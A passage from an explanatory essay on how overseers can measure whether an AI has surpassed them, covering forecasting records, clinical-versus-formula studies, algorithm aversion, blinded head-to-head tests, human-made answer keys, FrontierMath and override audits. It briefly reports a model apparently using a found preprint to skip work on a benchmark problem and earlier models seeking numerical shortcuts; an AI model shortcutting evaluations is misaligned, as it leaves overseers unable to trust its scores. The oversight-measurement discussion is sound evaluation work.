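| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench equals the performance of human experts, so the median forecaster was right that AI would pass them within the year. However, the final score covers only five of the seven tasks. The forecasts were too high on one benchmark and clearly too low on two, with no consistent bias toward optimism or pessimism.

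The forecasters did worse on questions less closely tied to benchmarks. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

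Starting scores may have helped the benchmark forecasters do better than the virology forecasters, who had none, but the comparison is at most suggestive. The two groups also differed in other ways, and Epoch AI's forecasters were people who followed AI closely.

### Clinicians and formulas

The oldest evidence concerns simple formulas that hardly changed, so the speed of AI progress can't excuse out-of-date estimates there, as it might in chess, virology and programming. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. For each man he counted how many of 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offenses, were favorable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

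By 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the subject in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, there were about 20 such comparisons. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the statistical method equaled or beat the clinicians in every one, after a correction to a study that Meehl originally scored for the clinicians. It also summarizes a meta-analysis by Grove and others of 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to business failure. The meta-analysis counted a study as a win if the difference was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. The statistical method won 64 times and the clinicians eight times, and 64 studies were roughly ties.

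In slightly more than half of the studies, the formula had not overtaken the clinicians. Grove and Meehl count ties in its favor because it is usually cheaper, which is a good reason to use it but doesn't make it more accurate. But the clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and still rarely beat it. Experience made little or no difference to how well they did against the formula.

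Most practitioners kept trusting their own judgement anyway. Robert Holt, a clinical psychologist and a friendly critic of Meehl's for decades, conceded Meehl's original point in 1986, 32 years after Meehl's book. He wrote that if many clinicians still believed they could predict better than a suitably programmed computer, this was "not only foolish but at times unethical of them".

### Why the estimates go wrong

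Overseers' own estimates are unreliable partly because overseers get little feedback on their errors. Grove and Meehl give this as one reason why clinicians do less well than they assume. A parole board that keeps a man in prison never learns whether he would have behaved outside. A code reviewer who catches a bug learns that the AI made a mistake, but one who rejects a sound change may never find out that it was sound. Over time, reviewers build up a record of the AI's mistakes without a comparable record of their own.

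People are also less consistent than they realize. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg used 29 clinicians' ratings of personality-test profiles to build an equation imitating each clinician. Every equation diagnosed the patients more accurately than the clinician it imitated, because it applied the clinician's rule the same way every time. Clinicians who know that their reasoning is sound could easily overlook how inconsistently they apply it.

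Feedback helps less than one might hope. In another of Goldberg's studies, judges learned immediately after each trial whether they were right, for 861 trials in total, and still did much worse than an equation with four variables. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested what happens when people see the machine's answers as well as feedback on their own.

In the first experiment, 361 participants acted as admissions officers and used data such as test scores and work experience to predict how well real business students had done. Some first went through 15 practice cases in which they saw their own prediction, a statistical model's prediction and the true result. Others saw only their own predictions, only the model's, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. The model predicted better throughout,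 but people who had seen its predictions were less likely to choose it. Their confidence in it was about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among those who had seen no predictions. Seeing their own errors did not significantly lower participants' confidence in their own forecasts.

The same thing happened when the task was to rank American states by airline passengers, even though people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of participants who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that could test it, even those people chose the model significantly less often than people who had not seen it perform. They had seen the model's errors one case at a time, and people seem to give more weight to a machine's small error than to a larger one of their own. An overseer who relies on memory to compare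 an AI's errors with their own is in much the same position.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to have found the opposite. They gave participants a piece of advice and measured how far they moved toward it:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw an estimate of 163 pounds, which was one pound off. People moved their guesses 45% of the way towards the estimate, on average, if they were told it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they were told it came from other people. When 119 specialists in the study of judgement predicted the result of a similar experiment about romantic attraction, they expected the opposite on average, that people would prefer human advice.

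The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm perform, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also preferred the model or were indifferent before they saw any results. People seem to favor algorithms at first and turn against them after seeing their errors. In Logg and colleagues' airline task, people were also less likely to choose the algorithm over themselves (66%) than over another participant (88%).

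Both conditions that favor aversion apply to overseers, because their job is to look for the AI's errors and the alternative to the AI's judgement is their own. This suggests overseers will usually be late to notice that an AI has overtaken them, which is consistent with the finding that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. But the participants in the aversion experiments were mostly students and online workers betting a few dollars on simple models. The developers in METR's study are a counterexample, since they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and still thought it was saving them time. Perhaps people are more likely to overrate an AI that helps with their work than one that might replace their judgement.

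Estimates can also be wrong because people judge an AI by an earlier version of it, as Go professionals did when they judged AlphaGo by games it had played five months earlier. Epoch AI's forecasters show some sign of this. They started from a revenue figure that was months old, and correcting it would have removed part of their error. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecasters who expected slower progress were reasoning from the 55% starting score after o3 had reached 71.7%. Working overseers were not asked in any of these studies which version of the AI they had in mind, so how much this contributes to recognition lag is a guess. The question would be easy to add to any staff survey. Measurements go out of date too, and anyone who cites METR's 19% slowdown as a fact about current tools is relying on results from early 2025 models.

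Meehl attributed clinicians' resistance to statistical prediction partly to professional identity, including fear of losing their jobs, attachment to their theories and a self-image tied to their skill. Grove and Meehl compare them to senior law partners who learn that paralegals can predict an appeal court's rulings as well as they can. This explanation is plausible, but Grove and Meehl did not measure it, and they think poor scientific education was probably the biggest single cause. Many clinicians did not know that anybody had compared their predictions with statistical ones.

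The experiments give the identity explanation some indirect support. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. But they were students with no career in admissions to protect, so this may be ordinary overconfidence. Logg and colleagues also tested 70 national security professionals, who gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. Professionals differ from online workers in many ways, so this result does not isolate the effect of identity either.

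A team's willingness to use an AI is weak evidence that the team has recognized a crossover. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Overseers who can override the AI may therefore adopt it readily while still believing that it is good because of their changes.

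## Testing the overseer and the AI separately on the same cases

If overseers can't tell from daily experience whether the AI has overtaken them, the most direct remedy is to test both separately on the same cases and score them against the same answer key. This can reveal a crossover in doing the work if the cases are problems to solve, such as patients to diagnose, or in judging it if they are finished work, such as code changes that may be faulty. It can't reveal a crossover in joint work, because neither the overseer nor the AI corrects the other's answers.

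### How to run the test

The cases should be a random sample of the team's recent work, because people who pick cases by hand tend to choose memorable ones, which are often unusually hard or famous for one side's failure. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which selects cases for difficulty and teaching value. None of the patients was healthy, so the test could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease the patient doesn't have. In an ordinary clinic, where many patients have something minor, such false alarms could matter more than rare diseases.

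Recent cases are best because older ones may have been in the AI's training data. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended, and found that the AI did at least as well on them as on the rest. The overseer also shouldn't get cases they have handled before. A team worried about rare, dangerous cases can add extra ones but should score them separately, because otherwise the overall result describes a mix of cases that never occurs in its work.

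Before anyone sees a result, the team should write down what counts as a correct answer, how many cases it will use and which score it will use to compare the two sides. If it instead calculates five unrelated scores and reports the most striking one, the chance of finding a "significant" difference between two equally good parties rises from 5% to about 23%. Adding cases until one side is clearly ahead also raises the chance of a false result. In the MAI-DxO test, a diagnosis counted as correct if it scored at least 4 on a five-point scale, because an error small enough to earn a 4 would leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged. This is a good way to set a pass mark because it depends on what happens to the patient, not on how the scores turn out.

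The person and the AI must then answer without seeing each other's work. People shift their answers towards an algorithm's, as in the weight-guessing experiment, so the score of an overseer who has seen the AI's answer partly reflects the AI's ability. Real case files often already contain an answer, such as a draft by the AI or a doctor's note that names the suspected disease, and someone has to remove it. Microsoft used another language model for this, the "gatekeeper", which held the case file and released only the findings that the physician or the AI asked for. A panel of physicians checked 508 of its replies and flagged eight as potentially problematic, but none of the eight revealed the diagnosis.

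Testers should give people the time and tools they have at work. Reports often omit these conditions, which makes a human baseline (the score of the people compared with the AI) hard to interpret. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that work with images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those mentioned a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, recommends reporting the number of people, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports with the standard and found many of the recommended details in only some reports and a few in none.

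A team deciding whether the human or the AI should check the other needs to know how each performs under its own working conditions. If the overseer normally phones a colleague about difficult cases, a test that forbids the call will underrate the oversight the team actually has. Some researchers take fairness to mean identical conditions, which is sensible when comparing diagnostic skill. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compared an AI agent called MIRA with two groups of physicians working under the same conditions. One group consisted of specialists with 7 to 11 years of practice, and the other was mostly junior doctors.

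If grading takes any judgement, the graders must not know whether an answer came from the overseer or the AI. The admissions experiment suggests that people can judge a machine's errors more harshly than their own, while a grader who hopes the AI will succeed may be too generous. Removing the names may not be enough, because AI answers often have a recognizable length and tone. It helps to have both the overseer and the AI answer in the same short format.

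An AI grader raises a similar problem. Microsoft used OpenAI's o3 to grade the diagnoses, but the version of MAI-DxO with the best results also ran on o3. Microsoft's in-house physicians therefore regraded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the human ones. They disagreed with o3 on five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict. This is reassuring, although the physicians were grading their own employer's system.

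### Comparing the answers case by case

Suppose an AI and its overseer have each answered the same 500 cases.

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| AI wrong | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| Total | 385 | 115 | 500 |

The AI was right in 80% of the 500 cases and the person in 77%. In 435 cases both were right or both were wrong, so these don't help show which is better. In the other 65, the AI alone was right 40 times and the person alone 25 times. If the two were equally good, each of these 65 cases would be as likely to go to the person as to the AI, and a split at least this uneven would still happen about 8% of the time, so the AI's lead may well be luck.

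McNemar's test puts this reasoning into a formula. If b is the number of cases that only the AI got right and c the number that only the person got right, then

McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The test statistic here is (40 − 25)² / 65 = 3.46. By convention, a difference is significant if two equally good parties would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, which corresponds to a statistic of 3.84. The AI's lead is just short of that threshold. If the same rates held in 2,000 cases, the AI alone would be right in 160 and the person alone in 100, and the statistic would be 13.8. Two equally good parties would produce a difference that large about once in 5,000 tests. The lead would still be only 3 percentage points, and the team would still have to decide whether that is enough to act on.

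A result below the threshold doesn't mean that the overseer and the AI are equally good. The results from the 500 cases are compatible with anything from the AI being 0.1 points behind to 6.1 points ahead. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 3 points at this rate of disagreement, a team would need about 1,100 cases, which is a lot for a busy reviewer. With 100 cases, the AI would need a lead of about nine points to pass the threshold. Small tests can therefore confirm that an AI is far ahead, but they are of little use near the crossover, when the two are close.

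Using the same cases for the person and the AI makes the test much more sensitive. If they had earned these scores on two different sets of 500 cases, the equivalent statistic would be only 1.3, because one of them might have been given easier cases.

Published results often give only the two totals, which are not enough for this calculation. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a study in which an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency-room cases and physicians did so in 55%. With 76 patients, that is 51 against 42. These same percentages would pass McNemar's test if there were at most 21 patients for whom only the model or only the physicians were right, and fail if there were more.

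### How the choice of people changes the result

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, June 2025) reported that MAI-DxO diagnosed up to 85% of the journal's cases correctly, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians. In MAI-DxO, a language model plays a panel of five doctors with different jobs, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to needless tests. Both the system and the physicians started with a few sentences about the patient and had to ask for everything else. The physicians put their questions to the gatekeeper in a text chat.

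The 21 physicians had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. On average they got 19.9% of their diagnoses right, and the best got 41%. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case. Microsoft set no time limit but asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which may have hurried them. It also barred them from search engines, language models and all other online medical information.

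The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or specialists to turn to. Nori and colleagues listed most of these limitations themselves. They had banned searching because physicians could have found the original cases and their answers online. That was a real difficulty, but the ban meant the test measured what generalists can diagnose from memory, while the claim that drew attention was about how good doctors are at diagnosis.

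A larger study, published in *Science* in October 2026, tested physicians on the hard cases with and without textbooks and online references. It also added a set of more typical emergency cases. The 2026 figures in the table come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| Comparison | Physicians right | MAI-DxO right | Lead in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
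| 2025, hard cases, no references | 20% | 80–86% | 60–66 |
| 2026, hard cases, no references | 22% | 83% | 61 |
| 2026, hard cases, with references | 36% | 83% | 47 |
| 2026, typical emergency cases | 47% | 80% | 33 |

The critics were right that the restrictions mattered. Giving physicians their references cut the AI's lead from 61 points to 47, and the AI went from "four times as accurate" to a little over twice as accurate. Its lead was smaller still on the typical emergency cases, mostly because the physicians did better. But none of these changes brought the physicians close to the AI, so anyone who dismissed the 2025 result because the baseline was unfair would have been wrong about which side was ahead. An unfair baseline is a good reason to repeat the test with a fair one, which could confirm the first result or overturn it.

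Every physician in these comparisons worked alone, and Microsoft tested no specialist teams. In practice, a generalist who suspects an unusual cancer refers the patient to an oncologist. Nori and colleagues leave open whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital. For oversight, the right baseline is whoever would check the AI's diagnoses. A rural practice with no specialist to call could reasonably start from the 36% and 47% figures, but a teaching hospital that sends hard cases to a panel of specialists should test that panel instead.

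These cases were all simulated, so nobody examined a patient or learned whether the patient would have recovered. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones.

### Two claims that came too early

In March 2018, a different group at Microsoft declared that its AI had matched professionals at translating Chinese news into English. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, took their texts from WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Bilingual crowd workers rated the human and machine translations one sentence at a time, and the ratings did not differ significantly. The researchers defined parity as the absence of a significant difference, which is risky because a weak test makes parity easier to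 reach. By that definition, the AI and the overseer in the 500-case example are at parity, and they would be even if the person had led by 3 points instead. To show that two parties are level, a team should decide beforehand what difference would matter and collect enough cases to rule out one that large.

In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) changed how people judged the same translations. They showed professional translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience a human and a machine version of the same text, sometimes a single sentence and sometimes a whole article. Four translators, who could also see the Chinese original, chose the version that expressed its meaning better. To catch careless raters, the researchers scrambled the words in some translations, and they replaced one rater who did badly on these.

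On single sentences, the professionals preferred the machine's version 103 times and the human's 86 times, a difference well within chance. On whole articles, they preferred the human's version 104 times and the machine's 74 times. Leaving out ties, the same coin-toss test gives (104 − 74)² / 178 = 5.1, which is above the threshold. Since the professionals also showed no clear preference on single sentences, the longer texts seem to have mattered more than the raters' expertise. Raters who see one sentence at a time can't notice when a name changes between sentences. In one article about a phone app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine used three different names, including "Twitter Move Car".

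Another four professionals saw only the English and chose the version that read better. They preferred the human translation by 99 to 44 on whole articles, and by 106 to 66 even on single sentences. The exact numbers are uncertain because there were so few raters and they often disagreed. But the results are enough to reject the claim that this system matched human translators, because the original test used isolated sentences, which is not how clients receive translations.

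The mistake was different in radiology. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, presented a neural network that they said could detect pneumonia from chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". The network and four Stanford radiologists each labeled the same 420 images. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

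CheXNet scored 0.435 and the four radiologists averaged 0.387, a statistically significant difference. But one radiologist scored 0.442, so the network did not beat the best of the group. The significance test accounted only for chance in which X-rays were chosen. With just four radiologists, chance in who was chosen could matter more, and four from another hospital might have averaged above 0.435.

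The radiologists also had less information than usual, since they saw only one frontal view and no patient history. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite evidence that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require a view from the side. The radiologists also did not know how common each disease was in the collection. CheXNet also had only the frontal view and no history, but it had trained on 98,637 images from the collection, so it could have learned how common pneumonia was there.

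The study also had no independent answer key, a problem that extends well beyond this study. The researchers scored each participant by agreement with the other four, so a radiologist's score depended partly on agreeing with CheXNet. This raised the radiologists' scores, because CheXNet agreed with them more than they agreed with one another. F1 is the same whichever of two sets of labels serves as the key, so the radiologists' agreement with one another can be worked out from the published averages. It was an F1 of only about 0.37. CheXNet's closer agreement with the radiologists could mean that it was better at finding pneumonia, or just that its labels were near the middle of their opinions.

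Neither result is good evidence about today's systems. Läubli and colleagues attributed part of the 2018 system's poor showing to its translating each sentence in isolation. Current language models can read the whole article first, so they may well have passed many professional translators on ordinary news. Claims of parity continued after 2018, and *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) examined a new set from the 2019 competition. CheXNet read X-rays that the researchers had shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and current systems are very likely better. The 2017 test can't show whether they now beat radiologists who have the side view and the patient's history.

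## Scoring the test when the answer key comes from people

In the CheXNet study, the radiologists and the network served as one another's answer key. Many teams have nothing better, because no laboratory test shows whether a customer's complaint is justified or an essay deserves a pass. They have to use other people's decisions as the key, and wherever those people were wrong, a correct answer from the AI counts as a mistake.

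### How a human-made key hides the crossover

Suppose that every case needs a yes or a no, and that a colleague of the overseer wrote the answer key. The colleague is right with probability h and the AI with probability m. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the AI is no more likely to go wrong on the cases the colleague gets wrong than on any others. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

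expected agreement = mh + (1 − m)(1 − h)

If the colleague is right 90% of the time and the AI 98%, the AI's score against the colleague's answers is 0.882 + 0.002, or 88.4%. In 1,000 cases, the AI would be marked wrong 116 times, and in 98 of those the colleague would be the one who was wrong. Even a perfect AI would score only 90%. A manager who believes the staff are about 90% accurate, and who reads 88.4% as the AI's accuracy, will conclude that the AI is slightly behind when it is eight percentage points ahead.

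The way around this is to score the overseer against the same key. If the overseer is also right 90% of the time, the two people agree in 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%, of cases. The AI's 88.4% now looks good. Subtracting h² + (1 − h)², the expected agreement between two equally accurate people, from the first formula gives

AI–person agreement − person–person agreement = (m − h)(2h − 1)

In this example, the difference is 0.08 × 0.8, or 6.4 points. As long as people do better than chance, the difference is positive if the AI is ahead and negative if it is behind. But it shrinks as the people become less accurate. If they were right only 60% of the time, the same eight-point lead would produce a difference of 1.6 points, and a team would need thousands of cases to detect it. The method requires two people to have answered the same cases independently, so a team with only one set of human answers can't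 use it.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

With two people and an AI, there are three pairs, and the three agreement rates are enough to work out how accurate each party is. First convert each agreement rate A to E = 2A − 1, which is 0 if the pair agrees no more often than two coins and 1 if it always agrees. If errors are independent, then

(2m − 1)² = E(AI, first person) × E(AI, second person) / E(first person, second person)

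In the example, the agreement rates of 88.4%, 88.4% and 82% become 0.768, 0.768 and 0.64. The right-hand side is 0.9216, its square root is 0.96, and m is 98%. Swapping the roles gives each person's accuracy, so the two people need not be equally accurate.

The estimate is sensitive to chance. In a test of 500 cases, luck could plausibly lower the two people's agreement from 82% to 79%. With the other two rates unchanged, the formula would then put the AI's accuracy slightly above 100%.

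*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) solves a more general version of the problem for patient records. Its method handles questions with more than two possible answers. It starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority's, and estimates how often each observer errs against that guess. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to the observers who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing, a process Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". Unlike the simple formula, the method also estimates separate error rates for different kinds of case. That matters for a code reviewer who approves nearly everything and so errs mostly on faulty changes. A team can include its AI as one more observer.

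*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) uses weaker assumptions and derives bounds instead of estimates. If people tend to be right on the same cases, their average accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement between them, so 82% agreement implies an average accuracy of at most 90.6%. The AI's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the people's combined answer, provided that the AI is more likely to be right than to make the same mistake when that answer is wrong. If the AI's minimum is above the people's maximum, the AI is more accurate than the average person.

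They applied this to two language tasks. In one, five people had judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The ceiling for the average person was 87.9%, and the best model agreed with the combined labels 91.9% of the time. With 10,000 test items, they could be more than 99.9% confident that the model was ahead. In the other task, judging whether a text is positive or negative, the best model led 97.1% to 93.9%. With only 1,821 items, they could be at most 62% confident.

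### When the AI has learned people's mistakes

All of these methods can fail if the AI makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, which can easily happen if it learned the task from their past decisions. An AI that copies all of the colleague's answers, including the wrong ones, scores 100% against the colleague's key but is right only 90% of the time. If it then stopped copying those mistakes and became 98% accurate, its score would fall to 88.4%.

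Adding a second person doesn't solve this. The AI and the colleague each agree with the second person 82% of the time. The three-way formula then estimates accuracy at 100% for the AI and the colleague and 82% for the second person, although all three are right 90% of the time.

Mistakes that people share with one another have the opposite effect. If two people learned the same wrong rule and always make the same mistakes, they agree in every case. An AI that is right 98% of the time agrees with each of them in only 88.4% of cases, so it appears to be well behind them. Before trusting any agreement score, a team should find out where its AI and its staff learned the task.

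Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on images of 20 to 40 objects, where annotators (people who label data) had to pick the most common color or shape and the right answer was known. The assumptions held. But the image models had learned from computer-generated examples, not the annotators' labels, so they couldn't have picked up the annotators' mistakes. The assumptions are least certain for the language models, which had learned from human labels and gave the most interesting result.

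Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small number of answers known for certain as a check. A person who is right 90% of the time will get about 20 of 200 such cases wrong. An AI that copies the person would repeat all 20 mistakes, while an AI with 98% accuracy and independent errors would probably repeat at most one.

### Tests that reward agreement

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test of whether a language model can replace human annotators. The model and at least three human annotators label the same 50 to 100 items. The testers leave out one annotator at a time and count how often the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the excluded person does, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. The model passes if, after an allowance for its lower cost, it beats at least half of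 the annotators.

In the running example, with three people, the two counts would be 98.4% for the AI and 92.0% for the person, the same 6.4-point gap as before. In the experiments, at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets. For images of skin lesions, the models did well on questions about color but poorly on questions about shape.

A pass is not evidence of a crossover, because the allowance for cost is large. Calderon and colleagues set it at 20 percentage points when the annotators are experts. On yes/no questions with independent errors, an AI that was right 70% of the time would then pass against experts who were right 90% of the time, given enough cases. That allowance may suit a researcher with a small budget, but a team looking for a crossover should set it to zero. Calderon and colleagues also prove that a model gets the best possible score by always giving the majority's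 answer, so an AI loses points when it correctly departs from the majority.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item, so it would suit a team whose overseers handle different cases. For each item, it replaces one human answer with the AI's, then tests whether the mixed panel agrees with itself about as well as the all-human panel did. About 100 items are often enough, and language models passed in roughly half of the setups. In simulations where the truth was known, the test was correct more often than earlier methods. However, it still rewards an AI for preserving whatever the people have in common, including any mistakes they share.

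### Better answer keys

The simplest improvement is to have more people write the key. The table gives the expected percentage scores in the running example when the key is the majority answer of the overseer's colleagues. The overseer must not be one of the people who write the key.

| Who writes the key | Overseer | AI | Perfect AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One colleague | 82.0 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
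| Three colleagues | 87.8 | 95.3 | 97.2 |
| Five colleagues | 89.3 | 97.2 | 99.1 |

These numbers again assume independent errors. When most people make the same mistake on a case, the majority will outvote the one person who sees the answer. Specialists are therefore a better choice. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, used a panel of radiologists.

Even with a good key, the human score depends on how carefully people work. In 2016, Microsoft announced that its speech recognizer had matched professional transcribers, who got 5.9% of the words wrong in a set of recorded phone calls. IBM then used a more careful procedure and measured a human error rate of 5.1%. Microsoft's system reached that rate later in 2017, so the first announcement was slightly early.

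Adjudication takes less work than a full panel because experts re-examine only the cases where the AI and the key disagree. In the running example, that is 116 cases out of 1,000. If the experts settle every dispute correctly, the AI scores 98.2% and the colleague 90.2%. Both scores are slightly too high because the AI and the colleague made the same mistake in two cases, which the experts never reviewed. An AI that copied the colleague would never disagree with the key, so both would score 100% and the colleague's mistakes would go undetected. The experts should therefore also check a random sample of the undisputed cases, without knowing who gave which answer.

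Sometimes later events reveal the right answer, as when a follow-up scan shows whether a shadow was a tumor. This evidence is the hardest to dispute, but it can take so long to arrive that the team has already replaced the AI it tested. And some decisions, such as refusing parole, prevent the events that would have shown whether they were right.

FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows how many errors an answer key can contain even when experts write it. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives the original estimate that 7% of the problems were faulty. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch AI, while evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro, found problems with two questions that several models should have received credit for solving. OpenAI's testing also found more errors than expected. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6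 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screen the problems for errors before mathematicians reviewed them.

The audit led Epoch AI to correct 135 of the 350 problems and remove another 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. That is 42% of the benchmark, six times the original estimate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the ranking of the models stayed similar but scores rose across the board. A faulty key can therefore be good enough for comparing AI systems and still badly understate their ability. On Tier 4, the hardest part, 19 of the original 50 problems had errors. If nobody could have solved those 19 as written, a perfect AI would have scored 62%, and its developers might have thought progress had stalled.

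### Mathematics, where answers can be checked

The errors in FrontierMath could be fixed because mathematicians can rework a disputed solution until they agree. Each problem also has a definite answer that a computer can compare with the AI's. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. Correcting the answer key accounts for part of the rise, but a 62% ceiling can't explain why the best score was only about 5% at first.

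A correct final answer doesn't show how the AI found it. On one Tier 4 problem, GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts but that Astra's solution was close to his own. There is also no human score on the same problems, so these scores can't show when an AI overtakes people. Epoch AI estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest ones several days.

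Machine-checked proof goes further, because the computer checks every step. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* takes 68 unsolved conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and states each one in Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify. An AI must prove or disprove the conjecture, and the checker accepts only a complete proof of exactly the given statement. Nobody has to know the answer in advance or be able to follow the argument.

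People still have to check that the Lean statement means what the original conjecture meant, and Bloom reviewed the statements that software had translated. Some mathematics is also hard to express in Lean, so an AI may find a correct argument but fail to write it in an acceptable form. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two of the 68, and four other models solved none. Nobody had solved any of these problems before, so the results don't show that people are better at them.

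When a proof is in ordinary language, experts have to read it. First Proof (2026) brought together thirty reviewers in October to grade anonymized AI solutions to ten research problems. Astra solved seven by itself, and a system built on it solved nine. But in the project's first round, which had no formal grading, the organizers found some AI solutions "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*.

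By late 2026 there was little doubt that AI could solve problems that had defeated mathematicians. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of these problems, on November 20. A chess champion can attribute a loss to nerves, but a proof is valid regardless of the condition its human rivals were in.

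The argument among mathematicians has therefore moved from whether AI can solve major problems to how valuable its solutions are. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics. They accept that language models can solve major open problems in many fields, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and warn that a flood of hurried solutions could damage the way mathematicians develop and pass on ideas. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that these objections "will not age well", because what counts as understanding has changed before and groups of people can work through an AI's proofs as they do with long human ones.

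Both sides could be right about AI's ability and still disagree about whether it has overtaken mathematicians, because they have different tasks in mind. No proof checker can measure understanding, so people would again have to supply the answer key. First Proof's reviewers made a start by grading more than correctness. They judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, and even the best system received negative average scores for the writing in a third of its answers. They would need to grade human write-ups in the same way to find out whether AI is worse than people at explaining mathematics.

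## Checking whether the overseer's corrections still help

An overseer who scores lower than the AI may still improve its work, as team Ash's reviewer did. To find out whether the corrections help, a team has to compare the AI's unedited output with the final result. If the overseer only reviews the AI's output, the two versions differ only where the overseer overrode the AI, so the team can audit the overrides and ignore the rest.

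### How an override audit works

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes/no decisions and the overseer overrides 80 of them. Later evidence shows that the overseer was right in 30 of the 80 and the AI in 50. The overrides rescued 30 decisions and spoiled 50, so they cost 20 correct decisions. In general,

change in accuracy = (overrides where the person was right − overrides where the AI was right) / all decisions

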